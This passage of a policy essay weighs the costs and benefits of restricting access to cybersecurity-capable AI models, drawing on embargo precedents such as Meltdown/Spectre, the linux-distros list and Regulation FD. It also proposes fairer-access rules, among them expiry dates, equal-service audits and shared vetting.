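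Open release costs society E in attacks. Restriction costs it the remaining attacks, E × (1 − G), plus L. Restriction is therefore better when

E × G > L

Besanson's appendix mistakenly adds the remaining harm, E × (1 − G), to social welfare, though the surrounding text makes clear that Besanson meant to subtract it. Taken literally, the formula gives higher welfare when a restriction stops fewer attacks. For an open release, where G is zero, it subtracts E and then adds it back, so the harm disappears from the total.

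Suppose that each month, open release would cause $2 billion of harm and restriction costs the market $0.8 billion. If G is 0.6, restriction prevents $1.2 billion of harm and society gains $0.4 billion. If G is 0.3, it prevents only $0.6 billion and society loses $0.2 billion. Restriction breaks even when G is 0.4.

These numbers are invented, but an E of $2 billion is not absurd. Anthropic puts the cost of cybercrime at around $500 billion a year, though it warns that the cost is hard to estimate. That is about $42 billion a month, so $2 billion would mean open release raised the cost by about 5%. L is harder to estimate. Besanson's paper gives a gain of $40–55 billion a year from its proposed neutrality rules, but it calls the figure illustrative, and the rules cover much more than restricted security models.

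G should also account for excluded defenders. If restriction prevents $1.4 billion of attacks but exposes excluded firms to $0.8 billion of attacks that they could have stopped with the model, the net saving is $0.6 billion and G is 0.3. G would be negative if the excluded firms' losses exceeded the losses prevented. Besanson rules this out by assuming that G lies between 0 and 1, and suggests that G may rise quickly as a developer excludes more customers. A quick rise is plausible when the developer is excluding criminals but much less plausible when it is excluding hospitals.

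A developer can also sell the model to everyone with safeguards, instead of restricting it or releasing it openly, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If those safeguards stop 80% of the misuse, the remaining harm is $0.4 billion a month, so even a restriction that prevented all of it would not make up for a loss of $0.8 billion. The case for restricting Mythos Preview was therefore strongest in April and May, when Anthropic thought that no developer had good enough safeguards. It still thought so on 2 June, a week before it released Fable 5. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within days, so 80% may be optimistic.

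A monthly sum also leaves out lasting effects. Suppose a two-month restriction costs society $400 million overall, but the patches partners make in that time reduce losses from later attacks by $50 million a month. The restriction pays for itself after eight months. But if the selected firms also keep an advantage that costs their customers $50 million a month, that cost cancels the savings and the restriction never pays for itself. Entrenchment therefore matters even to someone who cares mostly about security, because it can cancel the lasting benefit of the patches.

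### When attackers have other models

Restriction prevents less harm once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. Suppose it prevents 75% of the harm from attackers who have no substitute and none of the harm from those who do. Then G, the share of harm prevented, is 0.75 × (1 − the share of attackers with a substitute). The table keeps E at $2 billion a month and L at $0.8 billion.

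| Attackers with an equal model elsewhere | G | Harm prevented each month | Net gain from restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 | $1.5 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 20% | 0.60 | $1.2 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 40% | 0.45 | $0.9 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 60% | 0.30 | $0.6 billion | −$0.2 billion |
| 80% | 0.15 | $0.3 billion | −$0.5 billion |

If the share of attackers with a substitute starts at zero and rises by ten percentage points a month, the harm from restricting access begins to exceed the benefit in the fifth month. Open-weight models took roughly that long to match earlier American models on security tasks. A developer that restricted access for a year would do more harm than good for more than half of that year.

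However, substitutes also help excluded firms. If 60% of those firms can use an equally capable model, L might fall by 60%, from $0.8 billion to $0.32 billion. Restriction would then be worthwhile even with a G of 0.3, because $0.6 billion is more than $0.32 billion. The result depends on whether attackers or honest firms get the substitutes first.

Restriction probably did the most good in the spring, when a vetted security firm could get GPT‑5.5‑Cyber in May and most criminals presumably could not. A small firm that failed the vetting could not get it either, and by autumn criminals were using open models and resold access that many honest firms would not use. It has therefore become harder to justify restricting firms that only want to scan their own code. Restricting the writing of new exploits is easier to justify, because closed models have a larger lead there and an attacker gains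 more from the restricted tool.

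## Selective disclosure in other fields, and rules for fairer access

Security researchers have long had to decide whom to warn about a flaw before the public learns of it. They usually agree on an embargo, which keeps the flaw secret while the people who can fix it prepare a repair. A company warned during the embargo can protect its customers while its competitors' customers are still exposed, much as a Glasswing member could in April.

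### Meltdown and Spectre

In June 2017 Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, warned chipmakers about faults in most modern processors. An attacker could use these faults, later named Meltdown and Spectre, to read passwords and other secrets from a computer's memory. In *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, Manion (2018) told the US Senate that cloud customers were particularly at risk because they share machines. Manion worked at CERT/CC, a university centre that coordinates warnings about flaws.

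Project Zero normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reports that it extended the deadline for Meltdown and Spectre to 9 January 2018 because the repairs were so complex. Outsiders noticed that software makers were preparing for something serious, and the companies disclosed the flaws on 3 January.

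| Who | When they learned of the flaws |
|---|---|
| Intel, AMD and Arm | June 2017 |
| Maintainers of the Linux kernel | Around late October 2017 |
| Developers of the BSD operating systems | About 11 days before the announcement |
| Cloud arms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft | During the embargo; exact dates unclear |
| Packet and other smaller cloud companies | With the public |
| US government | With the public |

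The three biggest clouds were already patching their data centres in the week of the announcement, according to Fortune (2018). Tech Wire Asia's *Spectre & Meltdown highlight tech industry’s disparities* reports that smaller ones such as DigitalOcean were not kept informed. A Packet executive told DatacenterDynamics that his company had been "playing catch up". Linode (2018) complained that the hardware makers had given it incomplete information, and joined Scaleway, Packet and OVH in a shared chat channel. More than 25 smaller providers eventually shared information there, and Amazon joined them later, according to Digital Journal.

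Google had found the Meltdown and Spectre flaws and also ran a cloud that competed with the companies left out of the early disclosure. Intel told Congress that it had informed some partners but did not name them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*. The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that these partners included Lenovo and Alibaba. *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018) describes a panel where one speaker called the informed companies an "exclusive club" with unclear rules. Another said that telling only the largest cloud providers put the rest at a competitive disadvantage.

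Secrecy did serve a purpose. Kees Cook, a Google engineer on the panel, pointed out that if the news had broken in July, users would have waited months for any fix. But more people could have been told early. Each extra person makes a leak more likely, yet in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, Manion could recall only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had warned. Telling only a few people also did not guarantee good fixes. One early Windows patch mistakenly let any user take complete control of the computer.

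There seems to be no study of whether the excluded cloud providers lost customers. Larger companies bought Packet in 2020 and Linode in 2022, so missing one warning evidently did not ruin either of them.

An AI developer can give early access to a larger group with less risk than the chipmakers took on when they warned others about a flaw. Anthropic can monitor a customer's use of Mythos and cut it off, but a chipmaker can't take back a warning. However, each extra user requires more chips, so widening access to a model is more expensive than sending more warnings, which costs almost nothing.

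### The linux-distros list

Makers of Linux distributions, the packaged versions of the free Linux operating system, have a more open way of sharing early warnings. They use a private mailing list, linux-distros, run by the security project Openwall. Its members include Amazon and Microsoft, but also volunteer projects such as Arch Linux, Gentoo and Slackware.

Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* publishes nine conditions for joining. Among other things, an applicant needs users outside its own organisation and at least a year's public record of releasing fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public. Someone must also vouch for the applicant. This can be a member or a person who has been active for years on a related public list, so members cannot keep out a competitor just by refusing to vouch for it. The discussion of each application is public.

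Members may use a warning only to fix the flaw for their users or, in rare cases, to protect their most essential systems. They may not pass it to customers or even to other departments in their own company. When the embargo ends, whoever reported the flaw must publish enough detail for non-members to fix it.

The list allows embargoes of up to 14 days, though its preferred length is under seven. The median embargo between January and October 2026 was 6.7 days across 139 reports, according to Openwall (2026). At least one report exceeded the 14-day limit in nine of those ten months, though in four of them by less than a day. The longest embargo lasted 58 days, for a report that turned out to be what the list called "AI slop". Openwall publishes the dates each report reached the private list and the public, so anyone can check these figures.

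Even these rules favour established projects. A new distribution has to wait a year to join, and members are expected to share the work of testing patches and making sure deadlines are met. Volunteers at one small distribution who discussed joining said they had no time for this work.

AI is now shortening embargoes. GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop for Linux, cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from August. It also describes the Linux kernel's stricter policy of immediately publishing reports that seem AI-generated, on the assumption that attackers can find the same flaws. GNOME considers that policy extreme and unkind to maintainers. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Greg KH, 2026) quotes an exchange in which the developer Willy Tarreau wrote in late April that he had predicted the end of embargoes and now released fixes quietly, without unneeded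 details. Another developer replied in May that distributions then miss some of the fixes. When warnings break down, the harm often falls on people who depend on someone else's code.

### Regulation FD

In the 1990s American companies often told selected analysts and fund managers their coming results before everyone else. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, adopted Regulation Fair Disclosure, or Regulation FD, to stop this. A company that deliberately gives analysts or investors important unpublished information must publish it at the same time. If it discloses such information by accident, it must publish it promptly, generally within 24 hours. It may still share the information privately with its lawyers and bankers, and with anyone who agrees to keep it secret.

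The best evidence that the rule worked comes from *Sell-Side School Ties* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2010), which studied analysts who had attended the same university as a senior officer of the company they covered. Before the rule, these analysts' stock recommendations earned about 9.4% a year more than those of analysts without such ties. Afterwards the difference was close to zero, but it stayed large in Britain, where the rules on selective disclosure had not changed. *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD* (Gintschel and Markov, 2004) also found that analysts' information moved share prices 28% less after the rule, which is consistent with analysts having less private news to pass on.

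Some investors still gained an advantage from private meetings. *What Are We Meeting For?* (Solomon and Soltes, 2015) used one company's records of its private meetings with investors and found that hedge funds traded better after meeting its managers. The managers may have revealed nothing important, but a skilled investor can learn from small details.

The effect on smaller companies is disputed. Gomes, Gorton and Madureira (2007), in *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital*, found that small companies lost analysts' attention and had to offer investors higher returns. These companies had relied on private conversations to get noticed. But Eleswarapu, Thompson and Venkataraman (2004), in *The Impact of Regulation Fair Disclosure*, found that the trading costs caused by unequal information fell around earnings announcements, especially for smaller companies.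 Both effects are possible, since trading in a share can become fairer while fewer people follow it. The rule also arrived during the dot-com crash and shortly before American exchanges began quoting prices in cents, so simple before-and-after comparisons are unreliable.

A rule requiring release to everyone or nobody would not suit a dangerous AI model. Publishing a profit figure harms no one, but releasing a dangerous model to the public also gives it to attackers. Under such a rule, Anthropic would probably have released its model to nobody in April, and its partners would have fixed fewer flaws.

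The exception for people who promise secrecy is more useful. They can have the information early because they generally cannot trade on it. Similarly, a security vendor could have a model early to repair its own systems, but not to build products for sale until its competitors have it too. Glasswing's published terms in April were close to this rule. OpenAI moved further from it in June, when it let selected vendors put its models into their products.

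### Published reasons and open admission

Besanson's *The Inference Bottleneck* proposes three duties for a developer that reserves a better model for some customers. The developer would have to publish its reasons in advance, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and state the technical conditions for wider release, with regular reviews. A restriction that met all three would count as a genuine safety measure unless someone showed otherwise.

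These duties would mainly stop a developer from choosing the same firms every time for undisclosed reasons. The duty to admit everyone with a comparable need matters most, because a developer can publish its reasons and still exclude many qualified firms.

Besanson judged in April that Glasswing met all three conditions, and cited the inclusion of Google and Microsoft as evidence that admission was fair. This evidence is weak, because admitting two giant competitors doesn't show how a developer treats a six-person security firm with the same need.

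The proposal might not apply to Anthropic. A regulator would impose the duties only on a developer that meets all four criteria, including a score above 0.5 for competing with its own customers. Besanson gives Anthropic's cybersecurity business a score of 0.30. A better rule would apply to any developer that restricts a model and sells a product built on it, at least in the market where it sells that product.

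Wider admission increases the risk of misuse, because every customer is another account that criminals can steal or rent. If one customer in a thousand loses control of its account each month, a programme with 200 members has a leak about every five months, and one with 20,000 has 20 a month. A developer could limit the damage by giving most applicants only scan results and reserving direct use of the model for those who need it. If it lacked the chips to serve everyone who qualified, it could admit them by lottery or in order of application, instead of starting with its biggest customers.

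To check compliance, an auditor could compare applicants that do the same work and have similar security but differ in size. If the developer admitted nearly all the large ones and few of the small ones, it would need to explain the difference. Publishing approval rates and waiting times by company size would let outsiders make a rougher check.

### Equal service for competitors

A developer can also give a rival access and then serve it badly. In their policy essay, also called *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson and Celani propose barring dominant developers from giving their own products materially better service than similar customers get. They also propose non-discriminatory terms, fast dispute resolution, and penalties tied to revenue from running models.

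In their test, an auditor repeatedly measures response times and refused requests for both products, allowing for location and type of contract. A difference of more than 15% over seven days needs an objective explanation. Suppose Claude Security gets 95% of its answers within 20 seconds and a rival scanner gets 95% of its answers within 24. The rival waits 20% longer, so the auditor asks why. An acceptable explanation would be that Claude Security has a shorter path to the model.

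In August, Claude Security could use Mythos 5 but other vendors' scanners could not. A speed test alone would have missed this, so the auditor also has to ask which model each product uses. Besanson and Celani include access to model versions among the ways a developer can discriminate, and such access is easier to check than speed.

Requiring equal service reduces safety little if customers with unsafe products don't count as similar to those with safe ones. It would reduce the profit from a developer's own scanner, and so perhaps its investment in scanners, but the developer could still set the price of its AI model. Equal service therefore threatens investment less than court-ordered sharing at a regulated price would. Besanson also rejects perfect equality and suggests a tolerance of 10% to 15%, though that range is a judgement rather than a result of the economic model.

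### A letter from the Justice Department

Singh wants Glasswing's members to request a business review letter, which could cover how long exclusive access lasts, what the members share, and how they use the model. This would address the risk that vendors use access meant for protection to gain a commercial lead, or start coordinating their business plans.

The process can be quick. Singh cites the COVID-19 pandemic, when the department cleared several joint efforts by medical suppliers to produce and distribute protective equipment and medicines. A company that seeks a letter has to pay some legal fees and wait for an answer, but this does little to discourage investment. The letter may even encourage investment by making a lawsuit less likely.

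However, a company has to ask for the letter, and a developer with a questionable programme may prefer not to. The department bases its answer on facts the applicants supply and does not normally supervise them afterwards, although it can still sue. The letter would be more useful if the department published conditions that outsiders could check, such as an end date for exclusive access, and required a report when that date arrived.

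### Expiry dates

An expiry date would prevent a temporary restriction from continuing indefinitely. It could end only the selected firms' exclusivity, so that any firm that passed the same security checks could then have the model on the same terms. The developer would not have to release a dangerous model to the public.

A 90-day limit would have ended exclusive access to Mythos Preview on 6 July and let verified defenders apply three months earlier than they did. Anthropic would have had to design its application process sooner, and rushed vetting might have let in some criminals. An outside reviewer could grant an extension if the developer showed that a specific safeguard was not ready.

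Embargoes suggest that the time limit should also depend on what attackers already have. If an equally capable open-weight model appears on day 40, keeping qualified defenders out for another 50 days protects almost nobody. Compliance with the limit is easy to check from just two published dates, as on linux-distros.

But even with an expiry date, the same vendors could get every new model 90 days early. The developer would also have to reopen admission before each launch, so that a firm that qualified in July could join the next early group.

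### Credits for small defenders, and data centres for allies

Subsidies can help small firms that qualify for a model but cannot afford it. OpenAI's $1 billion in credits, spread over 200,000 organisations, comes to $5,000 each, whereas the first Glasswing members had about $2 million each. A small hospital may benefit more from a free scan and someone to install the patches than from $5,000 of tokens it has no staff to use.

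Credits do not weaken safety if recipients pass the usual checks. Developers who fund the credits have less money and fewer chips for other uses. Government funding lets developers keep their revenue but may make small defenders more dependent on one supplier, so recipients should be able to spend the subsidy with any developer. The useful measures of success are how many credits small organisations spent and how many flaws they fixed, not how many credits a company announced.

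Leicht proposes a larger bargain for countries that fear American restrictions. An allied government would provide cheap or guaranteed energy for American companies' data centres, and in return the companies would promise permanent access to frontier models. A company that broke its promise would lose the power supply and be left with an expensive, idle building. If the US government tried to block access, the companies would have a reason to lobby against it.

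This could keep a British or Korean security vendor from losing its supplier because of where it is based. The vendor's government can easily check on launch day whether its businesses have the new model. But a contract with a foreign ministry does not excuse an American company from American law, and the June order gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply, so the lobbying would come after the shutdown.

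A promise to supply every new model may also be unsafe if one proves unusually dangerous, and thieves could steal a model from a badly protected data centre abroad. Leicht accepts that host countries would need to improve their security first. The bargain also lets the foreign government decide who gets the guaranteed access. If it favours its national telephone company and largest bank, the selection problem remains, with the government choosing the firms instead of the AI developer.

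### When vetting favours large firms

Most of these proposals rely on vetting, which costs money, so even a strict rule that treats every firm identically can help incumbents. Leicht expects access to go to the few big start-ups that can afford the lawyers and lobbyists needed to get on the approved list. Suppose the paperwork, background checks and controlled devices cost a firm $30,000. That is 3% of revenue for a firm that earns $1 million a year and 0.003% for one that earns $1 billion. Applying separately to two developers could nearly double the cost, and firms would have to pay it again if every new model required fresh checks.

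A shared vetting service would spread the cost of vetting applicants. One accredited body could confirm a firm's identity, owners, security and permission to test clients' systems. Every developer could accept its certificate for a year, so the firm would pay once. A public fund could cover the fee for the smallest applicants. The service would have to publish its criteria, unlike the US government, whose framework for reviewing models is still secret.

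One mistaken refusal by the service could shut a firm out everywhere, whereas today the firm can try another developer. A criminal who fooled the service could also get in everywhere. To reduce the first risk, the service should certify facts and let each developer make its own decision, which would also avoid the antitrust problems a joint blacklist might cause. Applicants who are refused would need written reasons and a quick appeal to someone else. Large security vendors should not control the service, because they would be judging their own competitors.

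Developers can also require less proof for lower-risk uses. A firm that wants a list of flaws in its own code may need to prove only that the code is its own, while a firm that wants to write working attacks should face the full check. For small firms without formal accreditation, developers could follow linux-distros in accepting a public record of fixing flaws and a recommendation from a respected researcher. This costs almost nothing, but it favors people who are already known over capable newcomers. Newcomers could instead take a test on a practice network while the developer watches how they use the model.
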